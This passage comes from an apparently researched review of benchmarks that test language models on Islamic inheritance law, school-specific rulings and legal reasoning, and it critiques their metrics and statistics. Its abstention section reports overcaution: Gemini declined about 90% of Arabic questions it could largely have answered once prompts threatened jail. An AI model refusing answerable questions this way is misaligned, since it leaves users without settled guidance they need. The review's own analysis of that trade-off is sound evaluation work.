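| Model | MIR-E | Heirs right | Shares also right | Adjustment also right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.901 | 78% | 75% | 74% |
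| Qwen3-32B | 0.437 | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.391 | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.390 | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 0.368 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 0.328 | 9% | 2% | 2% |

A family needs the whole division to be right, so the last column is more informative for them than MIR-E. Gemini scored 0.901 on MIR-E, but had made an error by the third step in about one case in four. The difference is greater for the other models, because MIR-E gives credit for a few correct shares even when the estate as a whole goes to the wrong people. The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-OSS-120B has a higher MIR-E score than Fanar-Sadiq, but completed the first three steps without an error in only 20 cases, compared with 33 for Fanar-Sadiq.

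Most of Gemini's errors were in the first step, identifying the heirs. In cases where each model identified the right heirs, Gemini averaged 0.977 on their initial shares, Fanar-Sadiq 0.727 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.526. The two lower scores probably overstate how well those models assign shares, because weaker models tend to identify the right heirs in small, simple families, where the shares are also easier.

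One recurring mistake came in a case where a mother's share falls to a sixth because the deceased had four half-sisters, even though they inherit nothing. Some models correctly excluded the half-sisters but gave the mother a third, quoting the part of verse 4:11 that assigns a third to a mother whose child left no children. The next clause reduces her share when there are siblings, an exception the models had evidently not learned.

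When choosing heirs, models can exclude someone who should inherit (false blocking) or include someone who shouldn't (false eligibility). The table counts individual errors, so one case can contribute several. Bouchekif and colleagues don't give these counts for Qwen3-32B.

| Model | False blocking | False eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77 | 66 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 285 | 456 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 415 | 327 |
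| Llama 3.3 70B | 287 | 619 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 168 | 937 |

Three of the five models mostly erred by admitting too many heirs, usually distant relatives when closer ones were alive. Llama sometimes gave shares to brothers and uncles even though the deceased had left a son, which breaks a basic blocking rule. GPT-OSS-120B more often made the opposite error, excluding rightful heirs. Averaging the models' results would hide this difference. Wrongly excluding an heir disinherits that person, while admitting a false heir usually reduces what the rightful heirs receive.

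The models made these mistakes even though the prompt listed the relatives for them. Bouchekif and colleagues added the list, and told the models not to change it, because some models had misread the Arabic description of the family in earlier attempts. For example, "four daughters of a son's son" became four daughters of a son plus an extra relative. The list focuses the test on the law, but it removes part of the task MAWARITH is meant to measure, which is solving a case from an ordinary description. A family describing its own case to a chatbot would not supply such a list, so the scores may somewhat overstate how well the models would handle its case.

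### How far the MAWARITH scores can be trusted

The large gap between commercial and open models is based on only one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may not be typical. The test can't show whether its advantage comes from its size, its training data or its ability to reason in steps.

Some of the open models' low scores may be due mostly to a length limit rather than poor knowledge of inheritance law. All six models had a context window of 4,096 tokens, which had to fit both the prompt and the answer. Reasoning models such as Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B can use thousands of tokens before they begin the answer, and an answer that is cut off early loses its final shares. Bouchekif and colleagues don't report how many answers were cut off.

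Models also lose points when they don't follow the required format. Swaileh and colleagues tested five small open models on 200 practice cases, and Google's Gemma 3 12B failed to produce usable output in 193 of them. Its MIR-E score of 0.010 is therefore almost no evidence of how well it knows the law. The best of the five, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.347 with 19 answers missing.

Of the 500 test cases, 456 need no adjustment, 39 need 'awl and five need radd, which is too few to support any conclusion about radd. This imbalance also makes the adjustment step look easy. Gemini correctly labelled 372 of the 373 cases that reached the step, but "neither" is the right label for about nine in ten test cases.

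A Gemini model also reworded the experts' explanations, so the test could favour Gemini. For MIR-E the risk seems small, because the program compares heirs and numbers, which came from an inheritance calculator. The rewording matters more for anyone who trains a model on the 12,000 other cases, since the model will learn Gemini's way of explaining along with the law. One expert checked each of the harder cases after the rewording.

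All the reference answers follow the majority of Sunni jurists. A model would therefore lose marks for giving the Hanafi answer on a grandfather and brothers, or the Twelver answer on almost any family with a daughter, even though each answer is correct within its school. Bouchekif and colleagues announced the release of the whole collection on 18 March 2026, so later models may have trained on the test cases and their solutions.

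### The 2026 competition

MAWARITH supplied the cases for the next edition of the competition, in March 2026. Sixteen teams took part in the final phase, and *QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of the eight that also submitted a paper.

| Team | Method | MIR-E |
|---|---|---|
| CVPD | Qwen3.5-9B with a search for similar solved cases | 0.935 |
| Simplicity | A commercial model reads the case, a rule-based program solves it | 0.931 |
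| KMS | Prompting alone | 0.916 |
| QU-NLP | Fine-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters | 0.907 |
| PSL | Prompting alone | 0.898 |
| AGS-KSU | GPT-5.4 Thinking, prompting alone | 0.84 |
| Silah | Fine-tuned Fanar | 0.826 |
| UTLM | Prompting alone | 0.742 |

Each case contributes at most 0.002 to the average over 500 cases, so CVPD's lead over Simplicity equals the full score on two cases. That is too small to show that either method is better.

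Bouchekif and colleagues conclude that commercial models still clearly outperform open ones. This is true of off-the-shelf models, but the table shows that even a small open model can close the gap once adapted to the task. The winning system runs on a small open model. QU-NLP used an even smaller one, trained first on a collection of fatwas and then on solved inheritance cases, and it slightly exceeded the 0.901 that Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored without special training. Silah's tuned Fanar reached 0.826, while neither of the Fanar models in the original test had exceeded 0.37.

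The training and test cases come from the same calculator, in the same style and with the same names for the heirs, so a model can learn exactly what the marking program accepts as well as the law. It wouldn't have this advantage with an ordinary user's question. AGS-KSU tried a similar method with Qwen2.5-3B and scored only 0.30, so fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a good result either.

For CVPD, Swaileh and colleagues wrote an inheritance calculator to generate about 100,000 solved cases. For each question, the system finds the most similar cases and gives them to Qwen3.5-9B as a guide. Without them, the same model scored 0.347 on the practice cases, but 71 in 200 of those needed radd, compared with five in 500 on the final test. The improvement is certainly large, but the difference between the two scores overstates or understates it by an unknown amount. The collection is also so large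 that the system may often find a case nearly identical to the question, which would let the model copy most of the answer instead of working it out.

When the winning system failed, 42% of its errors involved blocking across several generations, and blocking was also the step Gemini had the most trouble with. Another 31% involved arithmetic with unusual fractions, and 18% came from 'awl, although fewer than a tenth of the cases need it. The remaining 9% were formatting errors.

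OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking is the newest commercial model in the results, but it scored 0.84, lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weak evidence that it knows less inheritance law, because the two models ran with different prompts and MIR-E can lower a model's score for renaming an heir. Some models wrote a synonym for "father's father", which a strict program could count as one missing heir and one false one. The 0.84 may also be a late addition to the table, since Swaileh and colleagues' blind-test leaderboard has no entry with that score.

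For the next edition, the organisers plan to add cases with a pregnant widow, several deaths in succession, a missing person and an intersex heir. They are also considering a ban on commercial models, so that other researchers can reproduce every result.

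## Giving one school's ruling and declining to answer

The inheritance tests used one set of rules for every family. A Muslim who follows a particular school usually wants that school's ruling, and a model that can't give it correctly should decline to answer. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly with questions about worship.

### A real ruling from the wrong school

Muhammad once led a funeral prayer in Medina for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died in his own country. Jurists disagree about whether Muslims today should pray this way for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Hanafi and Maliki schools do not prescribe the prayer, because they regard the Najashi's case as a special privilege of the Prophet. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe it, citing two authentic hadiths, and argue that a claim of special privilege needs evidence.

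Suppose a Hanafi asks a chatbot whether to hold the funeral prayer in absentia for a cousin buried overseas. The model replies that Islamic law prescribes the prayer and cites the hadith about the Najashi. The ruling and the hadith are both real, but the ruling is the Shafi'i and Hanbali one, not the Hanafi one. The citation doesn't reveal the mistake, because all four schools discuss the same event.

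The question comes from FiqhQA, which *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced to test whether models can distinguish between the schools' rulings. A model that ignored the school and always answered "prescribed" would still be right for two of the four schools. A stricter test would give credit only for getting all four right.

The same term can mean different things in different schools. In the Hanafi school, *wajib* (obligatory) is a specific grade of duty, while the other schools use it as an equivalent of *fard*, the general term for an obligation. A model can therefore use the right word with another school's meaning. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that their grading instructions did not account for this difference.

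### What FiqhQA found

FiqhQA has 120 questions on prayer, fasting, purification, marriage and divorce, almsgiving and pilgrimage. Each has an answer for each of the four schools in both Arabic and English, making 960 question-answer pairs. The team extracted the rulings by hand from the Kuwaiti fiqh encyclopedia, a standard reference work that sets out the schools' positions side by side. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the rulings into questions and answers and translated those into English, and people checked both steps.

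Six models answered in their own words, without worked examples. GPT-4o then graded each answer as fully correct, partly correct or fully wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers graded fully correct.

| Model | Hanafi, English | Maliki, English | Shafi'i, English | Hanbali, English | All, English | All, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 | 41 | 26 |
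| Fanar (9B) | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| ALLaM-7B | 27 | 22 | 21 | 26 | 24 | 9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15 | 11 | 14 | 21 | 15 | 7 |

These scores date from 2025, and none of the six models is current. In English, 38% of GPT-4o's answers were partly correct and 17% were fully wrong. An answer could drop to "partly correct" just for adding relevant information that the reference answer lacked, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o misled people more than half the time. The differences between schools matter more to a user. GPT-4o's English answers were fully wrong for 10% of Hanafi questions but 23% of Maliki ones.

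Abdelaal and colleagues object that the test is circular because GPT-4o helped to write it, took it and graded it. The objection is partly fair, since GPT-4o may favour answers worded like its own, but the rulings came from the encyclopedia. People also graded a tenth of the answers. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4o averaged 0.77 with the human graders in English and 0.68 in Arabic. The humans agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.82 and 0.69.

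### Does the internet favour Hanafi rulings?

Atif and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi questions because Hanafi material is more common online, for example on IslamQA.org, an English-language site that sorts fatwas by school. They call this speculation. Testing it would require counting the material for each school in a model's training data, or changing the proportions and retraining the model.

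Atif and colleagues' own results give mixed support to the idea that the Hanafi advantage came from English websites. GPT-4o's Hanafi lead nearly vanished in Arabic, where its scores for the four schools ranged from 26% to 30%, which fits that explanation. They say Gemini didn't show the same disparity, but in their table it scored 50% on Hanafi questions and 34% on Maliki ones in English. In Arabic it scored 31% and 17%, a gap that English websites don't easily explain.

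Errors in the reference answers could be another cause. The team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected mistakes they noticed in several entries, so errors in the other schools' answers may have been more likely to remain. This wouldn't explain why GPT-4o's lead appeared only in English, though, because both language versions came from the same rulings.

In later results from IslamicMMLU, the large multiple-choice test in Arabic, models did not generally score higher on the Hanafi school than on the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by school for five models, which Abdelaal and colleagues tested between December 2025 and March 2026.

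| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | 85.9 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 83.7 |

The percentages are consistent with samples of about 200 questions per school, so chance could move a score by about five points either way. Most differences between schools are no larger than that. The questions are multiple-choice, so the scores can't be compared directly with FiqhQA's. Although the scores are high, Abdelaal and colleagues list giving another school's ruling as one of three recurring errors in fiqh.

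*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, published in July 2026, found that open questions remained harder for six AI systems. The systems did markedly worse on fiqh and on topics where schools differ than on Quranic interpretation and ethics. These conclusions are based on only 25 questions.

### Telling a model to follow the Maliki school

*LLMs and Islamic Fiqh* (Alharbi, Almarwani and Aloufi, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) tested GPT-4o and ALLaM-7B on 550 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about Maliki law, covering purification, marriage and sales. The models answered under four conditions: with no instructions, as a general expert in fiqh, as an expert who follows Maliki principles, and as an expert who relies solely on authoritative Maliki sources.

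GPT-4o beat ALLaM throughout, and it did better when the prompt mentioned the Maliki school. The prompt may have raised its score by specifying which school's ruling the examiner wanted, without improving its reasoning or knowledge. If a question didn't name the school, a model without instructions could give a correct Hanafi ruling and lose the mark.

No score in the charts exceeds 80%. On true-or-false questions, someone who knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 80%. Both models did worst on purification, especially on multiple-choice questions. Alharbi and colleagues attribute this to the topic's complexity and the models' limited exposure to it in training, but tested neither explanation.

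### Which school a model picks when nobody names one

IslamicMMLU has 800 school-preference questions, in which every option is one school's correct ruling. A model with no preference would choose each school about a quarter of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash came very close to an even split. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and the Arabic-specialised models chose the Hanafi one 32% to 33% of the time. The Islamic chatbot Ansari leans towards the Shafi'i school, its developers report in *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026). They instruct it not to declare one legitimate position definitively correct, but this task forces it to pick one.

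Abdelaal and colleagues measured each model's departure from an even split with the chi-squared statistic,

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)²/*E*,

where *O* is the number of times the model chose a school and *E* is the number expected from an even split. With 26 models, a few will look biased by luck, so the team used a stricter threshold, which works out at about 14.9. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 passed it, with 16.06.

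This doesn't fit the result for GPT-5.1. On 800 questions, 35.6% would be about 285 Hanbali choices, compared with 200 in an even split. Even if GPT-5.1 divided its other choices equally among the remaining schools, χ² would be about 48. The published figures are compatible only if the calculation used no more than about 250 answers from GPT-5.1. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the leanings of individual models are uncertain.

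A model may also choose an option for reasons that have little to do with the school behind it. In the question about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian, the Hanafi option allows the marriage, while the other three reject it in slightly different words. A model that has learned the majority position must choose among three nearly identical answers, so its choice may depend only on the wording.

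Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models' Hanafi preference could come from training data from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. This explanation is untested, and it is a poor one because ALLaM comes from Saudi Arabia and Fanar from Qatar, both traditionally Hanbali countries.

They also found that more accurate models tended to choose more evenly among the schools, and they suggest that better reasoning may reduce bias. The correlation is moderate, has exceptions, and can't establish causation. A chatbot that gives a Maliki each school's ruling a quarter of the time is unbiased by this measure but usually unhelpful. The single-letter answer format also prevents the model from asking which school the person follows.

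### Arabic and English

All six models tested on FiqhQA gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic, although the rulings came from an Arabic book. The gap averaged 14 points. Atif and colleagues ran a paired t-test on the six pairs of scores and got a p-value of 0.0005, so a gap this consistent is very unlikely to be chance, but the test can't show what caused it.

Grading may explain part of the drop in scores from English to Arabic. GPT-4o's fully correct answers fell from 46% in English to 28% in Arabic, but its fully wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the shift was to "partly correct" answers, and the grader agreed less closely with people in Arabic. Fanar had slightly fewer fully wrong answers in Arabic (24%, against 26% in English). Gemma's decline was more serious, with fully wrong answers rising from 38% to 58%.

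In the preprint, Atif and colleagues wrote that the gap probably arose because English predominates in training data and evaluation. The published version lists training data as one possible cause and calls for further investigation. Their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim than that.

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two languages on 3,810 questions that each have one short correct answer, leaving out questions on which schools disagree. Of 15 fairly small models, 11 did better in English. Here are five of them, with the percentage of correct answers.

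| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| ALLaM-7B | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.9 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 25.8 |

ALLaM did 10 points better in Arabic here but 15 points worse on FiqhQA, so a model's language gap evidently depends on the questions and the grading as well as on the model. A judge model graded these answers too, agreeing with people on 79% of a sample of 200.

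### Why accuracy misleads when a model can decline

Some jurists say that whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. An ordinary accuracy score gives no credit for that half. Imagine three models that each receive the same 100 questions:

| | Answers everything | Declines 40 | Declines 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 54 | 9 |
| Wrong | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Share answered | 100% | 60% | 10% |
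| Error rate among answers | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Of the three models, the first has the highest accuracy over all 100 questions, at 80%, and the last has the lowest, at 9%. But the first model also gives 20 wrong rulings, while the last gives one. The error rate alone is also misleading, because it makes the last two models look equally good even though one of them answers six times as many questions correctly.

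A comparison of the models has to include the harm done by a wrong ruling. If each right answer counts as 1, each refusal as 0 and each wrong answer as −*c*, the models score 80 − 20*c*, 54 − 6*c* and 9 − *c*.

If a wrong ruling does as much harm as a right one does good (*c* = 1), the model that answers everything is best, with 60 points against 48 for the model that declines 40 questions and 8 for the model that declines 90. If a wrong ruling does four times as much harm (*c* = 4), the scores are 0, 30 and 5, so the model that declines 40 questions is best. It scores highest for any *c* between about 1.9 and 9. The model that declines 90 questions overtakes it only when *c* is above 9, where both score below zero and people would be better off with no answers.

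The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. A model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* is positive, which means that

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 4, the threshold is 80%. The right value of *c* depends on the question, since a wrong ruling on whether a divorce is valid does more harm than one on an optional prayer.

Declining to answer helps only if the model declines the questions it would get wrong. If the first model declined 90 questions at random, it would still get about 20% of the rest wrong.

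### What happened when researchers told models to abstain

Atif and colleagues separately tested whether models would decline to answer, using 12 questions for each school, or 48 per language. The basic prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt that it knew the answer, and threatened it with jail if it didn't. The strict prompt added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for the model's mistakes. The table shows the conditions with the fullest published figures, in percent. The last column is calculated from the others.

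| Model, language and prompt | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic, basic | 90 | 9 | 1 | about 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English, basic | 20 | 45 | 40 | about 47 |
| GPT-4o, English, basic | 0 | 56 | 45 | about 45 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic, strict | 38 | about 32 | 30 | about 48 |
| Fanar, English, basic | 25 | about 27 | 48 | about 64 |
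| Fanar, English, strict | 4 | 42 | 54 | about 56 |

The figures are rough, and Gemini's for English add up to 105%. This part of the study graded answers only as right or wrong, so "wrong" probably includes answers the main test would have marked partly correct.

Atif and colleagues describe Gemini's behaviour in Arabic as conservative and reliable. It was conservative, since it declined 90% of the 48 questions, but the five or so answers it gave are little evidence of reliability. Even if all five were right, the upper limit on its error rate would be 45% with 95% confidence, by the Clopper-Pearson method, which Rushdi and colleagues used for citation checkers.

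The evidence that Gemini declined too often is stronger. Without the warnings, 77% of its Arabic answers were at least partly correct, but with them it withheld nine answers in ten, so it must have refused many questions it could have answered usefully.

The warnings also had inconsistent effects. Under the strict prompt, Fanar answered "I don't know" to 84% of the Arabic questions but only 4% of the English ones. It had declined 25% of the English questions under the milder prompt, so the extra threats seem to have made it decline less often in English. The language and wording of the prompt should not have mattered this much if "I don't know" reflected whether Fanar could answer correctly.

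Newer models rarely declined in IslamicLegalBench, the test by Elmahjub and colleagues. Kadous and colleagues give these results for its 718 questions, including those for a version of Ansari that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| System | Declined | Fully wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.1% | 13.7% |
| Ansari | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7% | 12.0% |

GPT-5 declined to answer roughly one question and got about 98 wrong. Such wrong answers are often called confident errors, but these figures don't measure how sure the model sounded. The marking scheme doesn't reward caution, since a refusal loses more marks than a false ruling.

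### Declining too often, and alternatives to declining

Refusing too often also has drawbacks. Someone who has eaten by mistake during a fast needs to know what to do that day. If a chatbot refuses to give even a settled answer, the person may turn to a less careful source. When a model refuses every question, users also cannot tell which ones are difficult.

In fiqh, jurists separate what is certain (*qat'*) from what is only probable (*zann*). *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026) connects these grades with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Instead of refusing to answer, a well-calibrated model could give the probable Maliki ruling and say that it is only probable. The systems that Gaben and colleagues tested are far from this, since on average they stated more confidence than their accuracy justified.

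Atif and colleagues argue that in financial and social matters, refusing to answer isn't enough, and a competent system should notice what the questioner left out and ask for it. But their test, FiqhQA, counts only "I don't know" as abstention. A model would get no credit for responding to the question about the funeral prayer by asking which school the person follows, even though a careful scholar would ask the same thing.

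## Reasoning from Islamic legal texts

Besides knowing a school's rulings, a jurist lists what a ruling requires, explains why it holds and decides whether it covers a case that the old books never mention. The main test of these skills is IslamicLegalBench, which Elmahjub and colleagues published in February 2026. It has 718 questions in English. The nine models tested came out in 2024 and 2025, so none is current.

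### From 38 books to 718 questions

The questions come from 38 works written between the eighth and twentieth centuries, including short manuals, long commentaries, fatwa collections and the *Majalla*, the civil code of the Ottoman Empire. Most of the works belong to the four large Sunni schools. Four are Twelver Shi'i, three are Zaydi Shi'i, and two are from the Zahiri school, whose jurists keep to the literal text and reject qiyas.

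An associate professor of Islamic law read the books and wrote 271 questions with answers. The team turned these into 749 items and kept 31 of them as worked examples. One entry could supply several items, such as ones on who wrote the book, which school it belongs to and whether it covers a certain topic.

There are 13 types of question at three levels, which reflect how much training the expert thought a human student would need. Here are five of the types:

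- Recall (low). Who wrote *al-Islam: 'Aqidah wa-Shari'ah*? Mahmud Shaltut.
- Listing conditions (moderate). What did Abu Hanifa require in a *salam* contract, where the buyer pays now for later delivery? The contract must state the type, variety, description and quantity of the goods, the due date and the amount paid. The seller must also receive the money before the two part.
- Identifying an 'illa, or legal cause (high). Why do jurists forbid selling one debt for another, and when do Hanafi jurists allow it? The ban prevents usury and uncertainty, and they allow the exchange if one side hands over a present item immediately.
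- Analogy to new facts (high). A man sells a car that he plans to buy from a dealer next week. Is the sale valid? It isn't, because he is selling something he doesn't own.
- Comparison of schools (high). Does an invalid condition cancel the whole sale? The sound Hanbali position is that only the condition fails. On another view the contract fails too, because a hadith forbids combining a sale with a condition.

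The last two types are less demanding than their names suggest. The rule against selling what one doesn't own already covers the car, so a model can apply it without drawing an analogy. Another sample from the comparison task contrasts Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf, his pupil and a member of the same school.

For most types above simple recall, the model gets the book's title, author, school and period, and often a page number, but never the passage itself.

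### How the answers were marked

The judge model o3 scored answers from 0 to 2 and gave a 2 only if every core element of the reference answer was present. Refusals were marked −1, but this number is only a label, because the results are the percentages of answers in each category. The judge was given a model's reasoning when there was any but scored only the final answer, so a model could get full marks for the right conclusion even if its argument was bad.

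The hallucination count includes every wrong answer as well as partly correct answers with invented content. A model's hallucination rate should therefore never be lower than its rate of wrong answers, but sometimes it is. For example, GPT-5 got four of the 17 questions on legal maxims wrong, but its published rate corresponds to only one hallucination. The hallucination rates are best treated as rough. A single yes-or-no flag also can't show what kind of error occurred. *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* proposes six types of failure, each with its own evaluation criteria.

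For the two specialists' check of 140 answers, Cohen's kappa is calculated as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers that two markers scored alike and *p*ₑ is the share they would score alike by luck. The judge reached 0.78 with one specialist and 0.84 with the other, compared with 0.73 between the specialists. If luck alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.73 means that they gave the same score to about 84% of the answers.

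So the judge applied the marking guide about as consistently as a specialist would. But the 140 answers covered seven types of question and nine models, or about two answers for each combination, which is far too few to show whether the judge was equally strict on every type. The sample also left out the recall questions, which included most of the false-premise questions.

### Scores by model and by task

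Elmahjub and colleagues treat the answers models gave after seeing worked examples as their main results. The table shows those results in percent, with the third column calculated from the published task scores.

| Model | Correct, each task counting equally | Correct, each question counting equally | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.65 | 77 | 21.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.63 | 74 | 19.18 |
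| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.79 | 74 | 27.53 |
| Grok-4 | 61.69 | 71 | 27.61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.21 | 67 | 33.75 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.87 | 64 | 38.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.78 | 63 | 31.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.72 | 48 | 59.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.96 | 51 | 57.44 |

The official score is the plain average of the 13 task scores, although the largest task has 267 questions and the comparison task has five. Each comparison question therefore counts about 53 times as much as a question from the largest task, and GPT-5's lead over Claude is only slightly larger than the effect of one comparison question. The averaging also means that the overall error rate isn't the share of questions a model got wrong. GPT-5's official error rate of 13.7% would equal 98 wrong answers out of 718, but its task scores add up to 81.

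Counting every question equally has a drawback too, because the largest task is very easy. In it, the model must say whether a named book covers a named topic. The expert took the topics from the books, so the correct answer is probably "yes" nearly every time. A model that always answered "yes" would probably do better than both GPT-5, which got 250 of the 267 questions right, and Llama 3.1 8B, which got 261 despite having the lowest official score.

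The scores by task are more informative than any overall figure.

| Level | Task | Questions | GPT-5, % correct | Average of nine models, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | School of a book | 49 | 92 | 69 |
| Low | Author of a book | 48 | 83 | 59 |
| Low | Century of a book | 49 | 82 | 59 |
| Low | Whether a book covers a topic | 267 | 94 | 93 |
| Low | Which jurists a book cites | 83 | 47 | 31 |
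| Low | Stating a maxim or article | 13 | 62 | 49 |
| Moderate | Listing conditions | 34 | 47 | 26 |
| Moderate | Distinguishing similar rules | 21 | 57 | 35 |
| Moderate | Summarising a code's rules | 57 | 58 | 42 |
| High | Identifying an 'illa | 63 | 78 | 64 |
| High | Analogy to new facts | 12 | 50 | 50 |
| High | Comparison of schools | 5 | 60 | 36 |
| High | Linking a case to a maxim | 17 | 71 | 68 |

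Models did badly at source attribution, naming the jurists whose opinions a book cites. One question is whether al-Shaybani's book on sales mentions other views on manufacturing contracts, and whose. A model could guess the "yes", but full marks require the right jurists and their positions. GPT-5 scored highest, at 47%. Claude refused to answer 22 of the 83 questions, and it was the only model to refuse a substantial share of any large task.

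The results are broken down by task and not by school, so they can't show whether a model performs better on Hanafi law than on Zaydi law, despite the range of books.

### Why the harder questions scored better

GPT-5 averaged 76% on the low-level tasks, 54% on the moderate ones and 65% on the high-level ones. Elmahjub and colleagues call the drop on moderate tasks a "mid-complexity failure zone". All nine models did better on the high-level questions than on the moderate ones, by 17 to 38 points if every question counts equally, and a pattern that consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

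However, a task's level does not reliably predict where models fail. Source attribution is a low-level task, but its average score is among the lowest. The tasks with the lowest scores all require models to know the exact contents of a particular book.

Elmahjub and colleagues explain the pattern the same way. A model can discuss uncertainty, usury and possession in general legal language, which it has learned from many sources. But if it hasn't learned Abu Hanifa's conditions, it fills the list with plausible ones. They illustrate this mainly with two answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the *Mukhtasar*, an eleventh-century Hanafi manual by al-Quduri. Claude got full marks for explaining why jurists forbid selling a debt for a debt. Its answer on the conditions of *salam* got half marks and a hallucination flag because it added that the goods must be available and that the contract must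 name the place of delivery.

But naming the place of delivery is a real condition in Islamic law. SeekersGuidance's *What Are the Conditions and Contemporary Applications of a “Salam” Sale?* lists it among the Shafi'i school's seven conditions. It may also be in the manual, since islam.wiki lists an agreed place of delivery among al-Quduri's conditions. That page is unsigned, so it is weak evidence, but anyone with the book could check. If the page is right, the reference answer is incomplete, and Claude lost credit for a correct detail. The false-premise question about *salam*, which requires the model to insist on exactly six conditions, would have the same fault.

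The two answers were also marked differently. Claude gave four reasons for the ban on trading debts, while the reference answer has two, and it wasn't penalized for the extra reasons. But its extra conditions for *salam* were flagged as a hallucination. The difference is somewhat justified, because a list of conditions is meant to be complete and a discussion of reasons usually isn't. However, if extra reasons aren't penalized, a long explanation has several chances to include what the judge is looking for. Lenient marking of explanations could therefore produce part of the gap even if models knew both subjects equally well.

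The reference answers for the 'illa task are also rather general. Strictly, an 'illa is a feature of the case, such as intoxication, whereas "to prevent usury and uncertainty" is the purpose of the rule. A model that knows the usual purposes of Islamic commercial law could get many answers right without knowing which cause this author relied on.

Another explanation is that the harder questions often contain the rule. One of the maxim questions quotes an article that gives intentions priority over words, and the model must apply it to a sale with a right of redemption, in which the seller can buy the goods back. The model only has to explain that the parties really intend a pledge for a loan. The question about the car also includes the relevant rule, the ban on selling what one doesn't own. By contrast, the model has to list the *salam* conditions from memory.

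The moderate questions often depend on page references too. One question asks for the views of three Hanafi jurists on a guarantee on page 582 of a book. Another asks what pages 170 and 171 say about appointing arbiters between a husband and wife. A model may have learned the rule without learning which page of which edition it is on. A human jurist would normally open the book, and Elmahjub and colleagues didn't test how well jurists do without it. The order of difficulty that the models reversed is therefore an expert's estimate, not a measurement of how people perform.

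The obscurity of the books accounts less well for the gap between tasks, because the easy and hard questions come from the same collection. Obscurity can lower all the scores, but it would cause the gap only if the explanation questions happened to use the better-known works.

The high level also contains little of what most people would call difficult legal reasoning. Of its 97 questions, 63 ask for an 'illa and 17 for a maxim. Only 12 test analogy and five test comparison, and the nine models averaged 50% on analogy and 36% on comparison. These scores do not support the claim that models are good at the hardest tasks, but the samples are too small for firm conclusions. The best score on analogy with worked examples, seven right answers out of 12, is compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 85%.

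Elmahjub and colleagues also report about 9,605 cases in which a model failed a moderate question but succeeded on a related harder one. This exceeds the 3,762 answers the models gave to moderate and high-level questions across both rounds of the test because it counts pairs, so a single failure can appear many times. The count adds little information beyond the task scores.

A better test would include several questions about the same rule from the same book. These could cover the rule's conditions, the reason for one of them, and the result when one is missing. The scoring could penalise false reasons as strictly as false conditions. If the model still scored higher on explanation, general legal language would be a much more convincing cause.

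### What worked examples changed

Each model took the test twice, once without worked examples and once with them. With examples, the average official score across the nine models rose by only 0.1 points. Elmahjub and colleagues report that only two models gained more than a point, but by their own scores, four did: Llama 3.1 8B (4.2 points), GPT-5 (2.2), DeepSeek R1 (1.7) and Qwen3 (1.2).

These small changes depend heavily on the five comparison questions. GPT-5 answered one correctly without examples and three with examples, which alone adds 3.1 points to its official score. Without the comparison questions, its average would have fallen slightly.

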